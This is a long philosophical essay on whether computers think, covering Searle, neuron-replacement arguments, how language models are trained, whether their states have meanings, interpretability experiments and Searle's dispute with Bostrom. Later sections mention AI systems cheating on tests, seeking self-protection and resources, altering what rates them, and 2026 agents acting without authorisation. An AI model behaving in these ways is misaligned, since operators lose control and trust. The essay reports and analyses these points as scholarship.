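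The *Pong* culture is a useful comparison because it is close to a factory-built brain, though people made it from natural cells. Hitting the ball is clearly an imposed end, since the researchers chose the game and decided which firing would move the paddle. But they did not give the neurons their tendency to change their connections in response to stimulation. The culture is therefore somewhat like Tarzan's hammock, in which the vines keep their own ends while serving his. The analogy is imperfect because the neurons formed their own connections, while Tarzan had to tie the vines together.

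An Aristotelian would probably call the culture a collection of living cells, not an animal, because it cannot feed itself or repair a torn edge as a body heals a wound. On Millikan's theory, the mechanisms by which neurons learn have a long history, so they could give functions to new states of the culture, as an octopus's skin gets the function of hiding the octopus on an unfamiliar seabed. But the culture is not part of an animal that its states could serve, so it is hard to say what they are for. Dennett could treat the culture as trying to hit the ball, but a very short program also plays *Pong*, and treating that program as wanting to win would add little.

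This gives little reason to think that the culture has thoughts about a ball. It has about one neuron for every hundred thousand in a human brain, and it lacks a brain's structure. For the factory case, it shows only that neurons grown to order by technicians can keep the abilities of living neurons, as one would expect if origin does not determine what a thing is.

### From neurons to chips

Suppose the defender concedes that the factory brain thinks. The best-known way to extend this concession to other materials is to imagine replacing a brain's neurons gradually. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a commentary on Searle's first paper, considered replacing more and more of a person's brain cells with chips that respond to signals exactly as the cells did. The person would go on talking as before. Pylyshyn suggested that if Searle was right about the brain's special powers,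 she would at some point stop meaning anything by her words, and they would be just noises that the circuits caused her to make.

Pylyshyn intended this as an absurd consequence, but Searle was willing to consider it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he described several possible outcomes of such an operation. The patient's mental life might continue unchanged, or it might shrink while her behaviour stayed the same, so that she found herself going blind but heard her own voice say that she saw a red object. He thought only experience could show which outcome would occur, but an observer would hear the same reports in either case.

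In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that experience would survive the operation. If the finished chip brain had no experience, then experience would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade gradually. If it faded, the patient would at some stage see a washed-out pink while sincerely insisting that she saw bright red. Her reasoning would still be sound, since the chips do everything the neurons did. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience.

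In his other case, surgeons install a chip circuit beside part of the patient's brain, with a switch that selects which of the two is used. If chips produced different experiences from neurons, flipping the switch back and forth could make a tomato look red, then blue, then red again without her noticing. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that an experience depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, not on what they are made of.

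Both cases rest on a judgement about what is plausible. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers can answer that such patients' thinking is also impaired, while the circuits of the patient in his thought experiment work perfectly. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen gives a different reply. He assumes that conscious neural activity has a particular holistic structure, in which what one part contributes depends on the rest, so experience need not fade in step with the number of chips. He calls his reliance on this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply.

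The replacement argument is also about experience, so a defender of the final-cause argument has to adapt it before it applies to meaning. On Millikan's theory, surgeons give the chips a function by installing them to do what the neurons did, just as they give a function to an artificial heart valve. An Aristotelian can accept that a woman with a steel hip is still a human being while denying that the steel is part of her living body. If chips replace her whole brain, he may say that she died at some stage and left behind a machine that talks. He would then accept the outcome that Pylyshyn described, and would have to explain when she died.

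### Simulation and duplication

A brain made entirely of chips differs from an ordinary computer running a program because each chip takes one neuron's place and acts on its neighbours, so the brain keeps its physical layout. A digital computer simulating the same brain stores numbers for the neurons and updates them according to rules, perhaps using one processor for millions of neurons in turn. Chalmers thinks the simulation has the same causal organisation as the brain if the computer's memory cells affect one another in the right pattern, but Searle doesn't think the pattern is enough.

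Searle gave his reason in 1980, in reply to researchers who proposed simulating every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man who follows instructions for opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse. When the man has opened the right valves, Chinese answers come out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the system reproduces only the formal structure of the firings and not the brain's power to produce thoughts. A functionalist can object that the pipes do have a causal structure, and that people easily overlook what billions of them might do together. Like the Chinese room, the example will mainly persuade people who already doubt that organisation is enough for understanding.

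Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench us, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood, so Searle asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an accurate simulation automatically has the properties of what it simulates. By this standard, the factory brain is a duplicate rather than a simulation, because its neurons release the same chemicals as the woman's.

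However, simulating some things produces the real thing. A program that imitates an old pocket calculator gives real answers, and one that imitates a chess player can win a real game. Rain makes people wet because of what water does to skin, whereas an answer to a sum is correct regardless of what produced it. The comparison with the storm therefore doesn't settle whether thinking is more like rain or more like arithmetic. Searle groups thinking with digestion and lactation because he thinks that brain chemistry causes it, which functionalists dispute.

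To conclude from the factory brain that a digital computer could think, one must also defend the claims that thought would survive a change of material and that a program running on ordinary hardware would preserve the relevant organisation. Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle does not guarantee even that a chip brain is possible, because the laws of nature may prevent other materials from having the organisation that consciousness requires. If both claims are true, the conclusion applies to a computer that reproduces a human brain neuron by neuron, but not to one whose program wasn't copied from a brain.

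## Whether training gives language models meanings of their own, 2020 to 2026

To make the language models of 2026, engineers write a program that lays out a network and a procedure for training it, and the procedure sets billions of numbers inside the network. People write very little of a model directly, and they do not copy it from a brain. Anyone who says that a computer's states mean only what people assign them to mean has to explain what follows when nobody assigned a meaning to most of those states.

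### How training works

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model's neural network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic. The result depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Large models have more than a hundred billion weights.

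Training starts from random weights and repeats four steps:

1. The training program feeds the network some text that a person wrote, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in".
2. The network gives every token a probability of coming next.
3. The program measures the error by looking at the token that really came next, in this case "Paris".
4. The program changes each weight slightly, in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

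The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right token. The error is about 4.6 if "Paris" got a probability of 0.01, about 0.7 if it got 0.5, and zero if it got 1. In the fourth step, the program calculates how steeply the error would rise or fall as each weight increased. It multiplies this slope by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.28. Engineers call this method gradient descent and apply it to all the weights at once, over hundreds of billions of words.

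A model trained only this way continues text, whether or not the continuation is true or useful, so developers train it further on ratings. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe the common method. The model gives several answers to the same prompt, and workers rank them by norms such as truthfulness and harmlessness. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and developers then train the model to give answers with higher predicted scores. Developers also use automatic ratings, which don't require a person to look at the individual answer. For example, a program can check the answer to a sum or run code to see whether it works.

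### States that nobody labelled

Older programs fit the watch comparison well. In 1968 Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks in response to typed commands. He decided which symbol stood for a block and which for red, much as a watchmaker decides which numeral goes at the top of the dial.

People assign meanings only to a language model's input and output. They pair each token with a number, and they read the words that come out. Nobody decided that a particular number in the twentieth layer should stand for anything, and usually nobody knows what it does. The learned vectors aren't set by convention either, because training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. People could agree to swap the token numbers for "elm" and "Tuesday", but swapping only their learned vectors would ruin the model's predictions for text containing those words.

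A defender of step 2 can answer that nobody assigns a meaning to most of a watch's gears either. Only the hands mean anything. A language model's internal states may likewise mean nothing, while its output gets its meaning from readers. This answer is consistent, but the defender must then accept that the internal states either have no meaning or get it from something other than assignment.

### The octopus on the cable

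The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that form alone (the shapes and order of words) does not give a system meaning. In their best-known example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself.

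Bender and Koller took meaning to be a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. The octopus does not intend to communicate anything about coconuts, so its messages mentioning coconuts are about them only because the islander reads them that way. On their view, the meaning of a model's output is likewise derived from its readers.

They also expected the octopus to give itself away when the islander asked something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they retell the story with an octopus the islanders might never detect. This change removes the prediction about behaviour but does not affect the claim about meaning, which never depended on the octopus making mistakes.

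The octopus example supports the Aristotelian less than it seems to. An octopus is an animal with ends of its own, yet its messages still don't seem to be about coconuts. It lacks direct contact with coconuts, and the example leaves open whether a machine could have that contact. The octopus is also indirectly connected to coconuts, since it learned from patterns in the islanders' messages that arose partly because the islanders were looking at coconuts.

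### Words that come with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this kind of indirect connection may be enough for a word to refer to something. They imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student named Luke who texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

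Mandelkern and Linzen, following Kripke and Putnam, conclude that Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Luke's own knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Suppose he had never heard of Peano until he read one short article that made the same mistake. Everything informative he believed about "Peano" would then be true of Gödel, but his message would still be false, so it must be about Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech, because the word's history and experts' judgement determine which tree it names.

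A language model trained on the article would be in much the same position as Luke. The words in its training text already have histories of use, so the text is more than a collection of shapes, and having no experience of Peano doesn't by itself prevent the model's word from referring to him. Whether it does refer to him depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen offer the model's ordinary-looking conversation only as preliminary evidence that it belongs, and they don't claim to have shown that its word refers.

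One objection is that a speaker has to intend to refer to something. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that Luke's intention to talk about whoever proved the result doesn't make "Peano" refer to Gödel. This shows that a speaker's intention can fail to fix what a name refers to, but Luke still seems to intend to use the name as other people do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) holds that meaning does require intentions, even for the word "and". A model may use "and" in all the right inferences, but an electrical panel can have the same logical structure. On this account, "and" expresses conjunction only if the phrases it joins already have content. The gate that computes AND under one reading and OR under another supports the point that logical structure alone doesn't settle meaning.

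The meaning that Mandelkern and Linzen describe is derived, in the terms of the final-cause argument, even in Luke's message, because the name gets its meaning from a community's use. A biography is also about its subject when nobody is reading it, and nobody infers from this that the book thinks. So a defender of step 2 can accept their conclusion, but can no longer say that a model's sentence is about nothing until someone reads it.

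### Two conditions for grounding a vector

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the stronger claim that some of a model's internal states have intrinsic meaning. They take their problem from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every unfamiliar word leads to more unfamiliar words. A model that turns text into vectors, and vectors into other vectors, seems just as unable to connect words to the things they refer to.

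The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) takes two conditions for grounding from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world through a causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that language can produce only concepts about grounding, not grounding itself. But the two conditions concern a state's causes and history, which don't depend on how anyone describes them.

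For the first condition, they argue that language reflects the world because people write about what they see and do. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly suggests that people's references to things leave traces in text, which training can turn into stable numerical relations. Many steps separate a lump of uranium from a vector, but many also separate it from most people's thoughts about uranium, since few people have handled enriched uranium and most have only read about it or heard about it from someone else.

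There is evidence that models pick up some of the world's structure in this way. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained on text, a few examples pairing colour words with the numbers a screen uses to display them. It then did well at giving the numbers for colours not in the examples. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's finding that Llama-2 models arrange places and dates internally in a way that matches their order in space and time.

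A match of this kind isn't enough for meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that mappings between two sets of things are trivial to find, as Putnam showed with his example of a rock. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that two models can have similar internal arrangements even though they respond to different properties of their input.

The function in the second condition is meant to make error possible, which a match alone does not. When a model is trained only to predict the next token, its success is judged only against text. If a text says that Peano proved the theorem, a model that predicts "Peano" has succeeded, even if someone else proved it. But when developers train a model further to give truthful answers, success depends partly on the facts. On this account, states that helped the model give true answers lasted because they carried information about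 the world, so carrying it is now their function, and a state that fails to do so misrepresents. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the states that carry information about uranium are then about uranium "irrespective of any interpreter's gloss".

This would be the kind of intrinsic meaning that computers lack according to step 2. It wouldn't show that step 3 is false, because they explicitly do not claim that models understand anything or have minds. Thinking requires intrinsic meaning, but it may require other things too.

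Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model doesn't need cameras or limbs to have meanings of its own, and that adding them isn't enough. In one of their thought experiments, implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but it would still be predicting records. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they say that some recent robots, such as those running Google's Gemini Robotics models, are different. These robots' training joins perception to action, so some states last because they help the robot bring about a result. Searle's version of the robot reply put a man in the robot with rules that someone had already written, so it left out this kind of learning.

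### Changing what is on the board

Experiments can test whether a state carries information that the model uses. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over. The network received only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", without the rules or a picture of the board. The lists came from 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random.

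After training, the model's preferred next move was illegal in only 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with about 93 per cent before training. The researchers trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, and it still made almost no errors on games that began with the fourth, so the model had not simply memorised games.

To find out how it did this, they trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from the first network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. At best, the probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with roughly a quarter when it was used on a network with random weights.

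A successful probe could be detecting information that the network doesn't use. To test this, the researchers kept the list of moves the same but changed the network's internal activity until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. If the activity served as a record of the board, the network should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 test cases where the altered board could occur in a real game, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change in activity. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach, which could not have appeared in the network's training data.

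In a 2023 follow-up, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg corrected the first team's description. The simplest kind of probe had failed when used to classify discs as black or white, but in the later layers it was right on over 99 per cent of squares when used to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. This makes sense, because the model uses the same weights to predict both players' moves.

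In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study that applied similar methods to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a second network to break the model's activity into about 30 million components, which they call features, and labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". Before it answered, features labelled "Texas" became active, although the prompt didn't mention Texas. When the researchers suppressed these and put in features for California from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople", though the last change needed a stronger intervention. The researchers cautioned that their method gave a satisfying account of only about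 a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Ma and Kanai distinguish relabelling a system from intervening on it, and the distinction applies here. If a town agreed to read the long hand of a watch as the hour hand, the hands would keep turning as before. Similarly, the model would still answer "Austin" if its "Texas" features were called "California". But replacing the "Texas" features with the "California" features changed the answer, as expected from the labels. This test could have shown that the labels were wrong. Li's team did choose a less apt description of the board, whereas a town can't be mistaken about a convention it sets for itself.

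But a watch that shows the date can pass a version of the test. If someone turns the wheels from noon to midnight, the date changes, as one would expect if the position of the wheels meant "midnight". Few people would conclude that the wheels mean midnight in themselves. So an internal state can have the effects one would expect if it had a certain meaning, without having that meaning.

Othello-GPT is also a strange example of a network whose states are about a board, because its training games were generated by a program and never played on a physical board. Its activity tracks positions in a game, but it would track equally well the state of any other system with the same rules, such as a field of 64 lamps. There is a better case that the "Texas" features are about a place, because they came from texts by people who had dealings with Texas. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of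 Coordinated Transformations* (2026) separates three questions: which interpretation to assign to a network's structures, whether those structures represent anything, and what makes them represent it. The experiments support an interpretation well, but whether the states can also be mistaken by a standard of their own depends on what training did.

### Training as a source of functions

Millikan's conditions for a proper function fit training well. Each adjustment changes the network only slightly, so every version is nearly a copy of the last. Suppose a pattern of activity in earlier versions reduced the error by tracking which state a city is in. Gradient descent would then have strengthened the weights behind the pattern because the pattern reduced the error, which helps explain why the pattern exists now.

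The table compares training with natural selection and with the breeding of sheepdogs.

| Question | Natural selection | Breeding sheepdogs | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies? | Inherited traits in a population | Inherited traits in a population | The weights of one network from step to step |
| Where do the changes come from? | Chance mutations and the mixing of genes | The same, but breeders choose the parents | A calculation of which changes would reduce the error |
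| What lasts? | Traits that helped their owners leave descendants | Traits that suited the breeder | Weights that reduced the error or raised the rating |
| Who set the standard? | Nobody | The breeder | The engineers |

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats a model's random initial weights as the variation and gradient descent as a strong, highly directed selective force. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) considers the objection that the changes made in training are not random, because the slope of the error determines their direction. It compares training to selective breeding, where people also influence how the offspring vary. The comparison is imperfect, since a breeder has to wait for a puppy with a useful trait to be born, whereas gradient descent calculates which change would be useful and makes it.

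This difference matters less if learning can also produce functions, as Dretske thought, because learning doesn't need a population in which the less successful die out. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes Nicholas Shea's similar 2018 view. Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman's states would have no settled content, but holds that they could acquire it once he had learned from success and failure. Training a network is closer to this kind of learning than to evolution, so it can be a source of functions even if it isn't strictly natural selection.

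It is harder to say which functions training produces. Raters reward answers they believe are true. If they share a mistake, they rate an answer that repeats it above a correct one. So the states that lasted through training may have the function of tracking the truth, or of tracking what raters will approve. As with the frog's state, the same history seems to fit both. Automatic checks narrow the gap between approval and truth in mathematics, where the approved answer is nearly always correct, but they don't help with questions that no program can check.

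The difficulty is greater for models trained only to predict text. Such a model can predict a false sentence as successfully as a true one, so its success doesn't seem to involve the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière are tentative about these models. Their best example is a network trained on a board game like Othello, which can hardly predict the legal moves without tracking the position. Ordinary text seldom makes tracking so necessary, although a model continuing a description of a journey will do better if it tracks where the traveller is.

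*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different objection, that teleosemantics assumes a system already organised to use its own states. This counts against using the theory to explain how such systems first arise. It is less of a problem for a trained network, because later layers respond to what earlier layers produce. The replacement of Texas with California worked because of that response.

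### Whether the engineers' objective imposes every end

Suppose training gives an internal state of a language model the function of tracking whether a city is in Texas. The engineers chose to reduce prediction error and reward certain answers, so one might say that they indirectly imposed every function that training produces.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, supports a version of this view. It holds that a system has the function for which people design, deploy or use it, regardless of its training. Each part's function is whatever it does to contribute to the system's function, even if the engineers do not know the part exists. Ancient Roman concrete, for example, lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that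 would survive in the sea, so forming the structures was the minerals' function. The abstract argues partly against Clint Hurshman, who holds that no one's intentions give functions to the parts of an opaque network, because the engineers have no beliefs about how those parts work.

On this account, a language model's internal states have only derived meaning, even though nobody interpreted them. This is the best reply a defender of step 2 has to the problem of unlabelled states. But it makes the states' content depend on what people currently want from the model, as with Dennett's coin tester when it was moved to Panama. Suppose a company stopped using a model to answer geography questions and used it only to write nonsense verse. The "Texas" features might then lose their function, although replacing them would still change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" if anyone asked.

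States that work against the model's purpose are also a problem for the account. An internal state that helped a model recognise tests and cheat on them would contribute nothing to the job people gave the model. It would therefore have no function of this kind and represent nothing, even though engineers would want to know what it tracked.

The engineers' choice can be compared to that of breeders who decided that sheepdogs should herd sheep. A sheepdog's perception of a straying ewe is still its own, and nobody thinks it is about the ewe only because of what the breeders wanted. A good Aristotelian answer is that dogs had ends of their own before anyone bred them, and the breeders merely redirected those ends, whereas a network with random weights has no earlier ends to redirect.

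Butlin, a philosopher who has written on agency in machines, argues that the difference depends on the kind of training. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives rewards, gives rise to goals, he says, while supervised learning, which corrects a system's output against given answers, does not. Learning to predict text is closer to supervised learning, and the later training on ratings is reinforcement learning. If he is right, a language model could acquire goals in the later stage. Still, the engineers decide what to reward. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, made this point by comparing a language model to a simple industrial controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a steady temperature. People tune the controller's settings until it works, and humans judge success for both the controller and the language model.

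But an imposed end is not the same as a derived meaning, which depends on someone's use or interpretation. The engineers' objective concerns only errors and ratings, not Texas. Some states came to track Texas because of that objective and what people had written about Texas, and no one used or interpreted those states until researchers went looking for them. To infer derived meaning from an imposed objective, the defender must also assume either that whatever serves a maker's purpose gets its meaning from that purpose, or that only a thing with an intrinsic end can have states with intrinsic meaning. Dennett's robot, which spends centuries setting its own lesser goals while its owner sleeps, makes the first assumption hard to believe, and Feser supported the second only with an analogy.

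A defender can also deny that functions of any kind are enough for intentionality. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which bases its definitions on Searle's, says that intentionality is more than "representational structure" and requires a subject to whom an object appears as meaningful. On that definition, the "Texas" features could have the function of tracking Texas, and could even misrepresent it, without anything in the model being about Texas in the way a person's thought is. This is a higher standard than step 2, which requires only that a state have its meaning independently of interpreters. It also applies to the frog, whose state has the right kind of history whether or not the fly appears to a subject.

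## Whether being smarter requires thinking, 1950 to 2026

Suppose the final-cause argument is right that no computer's states have a meaning of their own, and that computers therefore do not think (step 3). Whether they can be smarter than humans still depends on step 4, the premise that whatever is smarter than a human must think. The best-known definitions of machine intelligence since 1950 do not include this premise, and some of their authors left thinking out on purpose.

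### From thinking to performance

The British mathematician Alan Turing began "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) by asking whether machines can think. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, he wrote, an opinion poll could settle it. He found that absurd and replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now known as the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

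Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests in which each interrogator talked to a person and a machine. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, interrogators judged it to be the person 73 per cent of the time.

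Turing expected the objection that such a machine would only seem to think. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. This is a good reply to someone who demands proof of feeling from machines but not from other people. It does not answer step 2, because that step does not depend on how well a computer talks.

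Turing's test is also a poor way to measure whether a machine is smarter than a person. A machine that did long sums instantly would give itself away, so Turing suggested that it should make deliberate mistakes. A machine that played perfectly would seem only as clever as a person.

In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His paper discusses meaning at some length, but his definition does not require the machine to understand anything. A critic could object that understanding a proof is an intellectual activity, so a machine that cannot think cannot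 surpass people at it. Even then, the explosion requires only that each machine design a better one.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1984 that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. A submarine crosses the ocean whichever verb people use, and Russian uses one verb for both swimming and sailing. The comparison shows that people can find out what a machine is able to do without deciding whether it thinks, but not that the question about thinking is empty. People who disagree about whether submarines swim already know everything relevant about submarines. If there is a fact about whether a computer's states mean anything, people who disagree about whether it thinks may not know that fact.

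### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the performance view a mathematical form in "Universal Intelligence" (2007). They had collected dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The table explains each term.

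| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed and done so far |
| μ | An environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ on a chosen reference computer |
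| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in μ, from 0 to 1 |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Suppose there were only two environments, one with a program of 3 bits and one with a program of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and zero in the other scores 0.1. An agent with an expected reward of 0.4 in the simpler environment and the maximum of 1 in the other scores about 0.08. The first agent scores higher, despite its expected reward of zero in the more complex environment, because the formula gives more weight to simpler environments.

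Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The result also depends on the choice of reference computer, and Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that an awkward choice can drastically change the ranking of agents. The formula is therefore more useful as a definition of intelligence than as a way to measure it.

Understanding affects an agent's score only if it affects the agent's rewards. If one agent understood a game and another looked up every move in an enormous table, but they always made the same moves, they would get the same score. The rewards also come from the environment, so an agent can score well without any end of its own. In terms of the final-cause argument, every goal in the formula could be an imposed end.

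In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He added that the definition leaves open whether one would have conscious experience, because his book was about the causes and consequences of superintelligence. Bostrom uses "intellect" for whatever produces the performance, so the word does not imply thinking.

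Under these definitions, step 4 is true only if nothing without thoughts could perform that well. Someone could defend that claim as a prediction, as Descartes did about conversation, but a machine could then prove it wrong.

### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

In "What Your Computer Can't Know", his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, Searle applied his argument about observers to superintelligent machines. According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he concluded that we need not fear "super intelligent computers intentionally setting out on their own to ..."

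Searle admitted that behaviour is often all that matters. If a computer can fly aeroplanes and win at chess, he asked in a passage Hibbard quotes, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" But he thought a malicious superintelligence was different, because its malice would have to be real, and nothing can have a real motive without consciousness. Levine notes in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that Searle still accepted that people can misuse computers, as they can any other tool.

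Hibbard replied that many of the dangers do not involve malice. A computer might delude itself about what it observes, or change whatever approves of its actions, which could mean altering humans if it worked for their approval. People competing with one another might also use very capable machines carelessly. He pointed out that Google was already working hard to make its self-driving cars safe, though nobody thought the cars were malicious.

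Bostrom did not rely on malice either. In his best-known example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, because they contain usable atoms. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, credits Searle with drawing out ambiguities in the concept of mind but finds that his review barely engages with Bostrom's ideas. That criticism seems right about danger, since Bostrom was worried about machines that pursue their goals effectively, whether or not they have the malice Searle argued against.

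A chess player has to guard her rook against a computer as she would against a human opponent, even if the program has no real desire to take it. The program's "aim" may be only what Searle called as-if intentionality, but she will soon lose the rook if she ignores the threat. The same holds for the tendencies that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described in 2008. He argued that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Dennett's survival robot would compete for energy for the same reason, even if none of its states meant anything.

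Searle could answer that this makes the danger an ordinary engineering problem, like that of an unsafe reactor, and that people are to blame for whatever goes wrong. His view of minds does matter for blame, since nobody can sensibly resent a machine that has no motives or hold it responsible. But his reassurance about machines rising up to kill us "all by themselves" depends on an ambiguity in that phrase. It can mean "from motives of their own" or "without anyone directing them", and a machine without motives could still be dangerous when nobody is directing it.

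In 2026, AI agents repeatedly took actions that the people running them had not authorised. These incidents show that a system can choose means its operators did not choose and would have forbidden. If that is enough for agency, the systems had it. But the incidents do not show that the systems had purposes of their own, because a system can break a rule to reach a target that somebody else set. Searle could therefore accept every report of such an incident and still deny that the machines had agency in his sense.

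### The case against performance definitions

In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, listed what most people say about machines that seem to think: a machine doesn't know what it is doing, only does what its programmer told it to do, and has no feelings. Minsky thought these sceptics were wrong.

Minsky's answer to the complaint about programmers is convincing. The General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, compared its current state with its goal and looked for a method that would reduce the difference. Its programmers told it what kinds of things to try, but they did not need to know which would work, so it could solve problems that they could not. Some people objected that such programs never choose their own problems. Minsky answered that anyone who solves a hard problem must divide it into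 smaller ones, so inventing problems is part of solving them.

The General Problem Solver could surprise its programmers without knowing that it was solving anything, just as Noë's clock keeps time without knowing what time it is. Minsky also says that the sceptics' arguments imply that ordinary people can't think. That is a fair reply to those who find only electric currents in a computer and conclude that it has no mind, since they would find similar things in a brain. But Searle and Feser try to explain how the two differ.

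Haselager (2024), in *From Angels to Artificial Agents?*, agrees with the sceptics about understanding but still calls some machines smarter than people. He treats smartness (the capacity to solve problems) and understanding as separate dimensions. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, won 100 games to 0 against an earlier program that had defeated the world's best players. On his view, it is very smart but has no understanding. Haselager would therefore accept step 3 for present machines and reject step 4. He thinks scientists might one day explain understanding and build it into a machine.

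His evidence that language models understand nothing is less convincing than the distinction. One example is a conversation with a chatbot called Kuki. He told it that he had lost control over his fingers, and it suggested looking for them on a hand. He takes this to reveal how language models work, but Kuki relied mainly on rules and replies that people had written in advance. His other main example comes from a language model, GPT-3, which in 2020 wrote about a lawyer wearing a bathing suit to court. Haselager expects such mistakes to become rarer but says the mechanism will still involve no understanding. If the mistakes were evidence against understanding, though, their disappearance should be some evidence for it. If they only illustrated a conclusion he had reached from the mechanism, his case depends on the mechanism alone. Experiments such as the one that replaced Texas with California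 suggest that this mechanism is more than a record of which words occur together.

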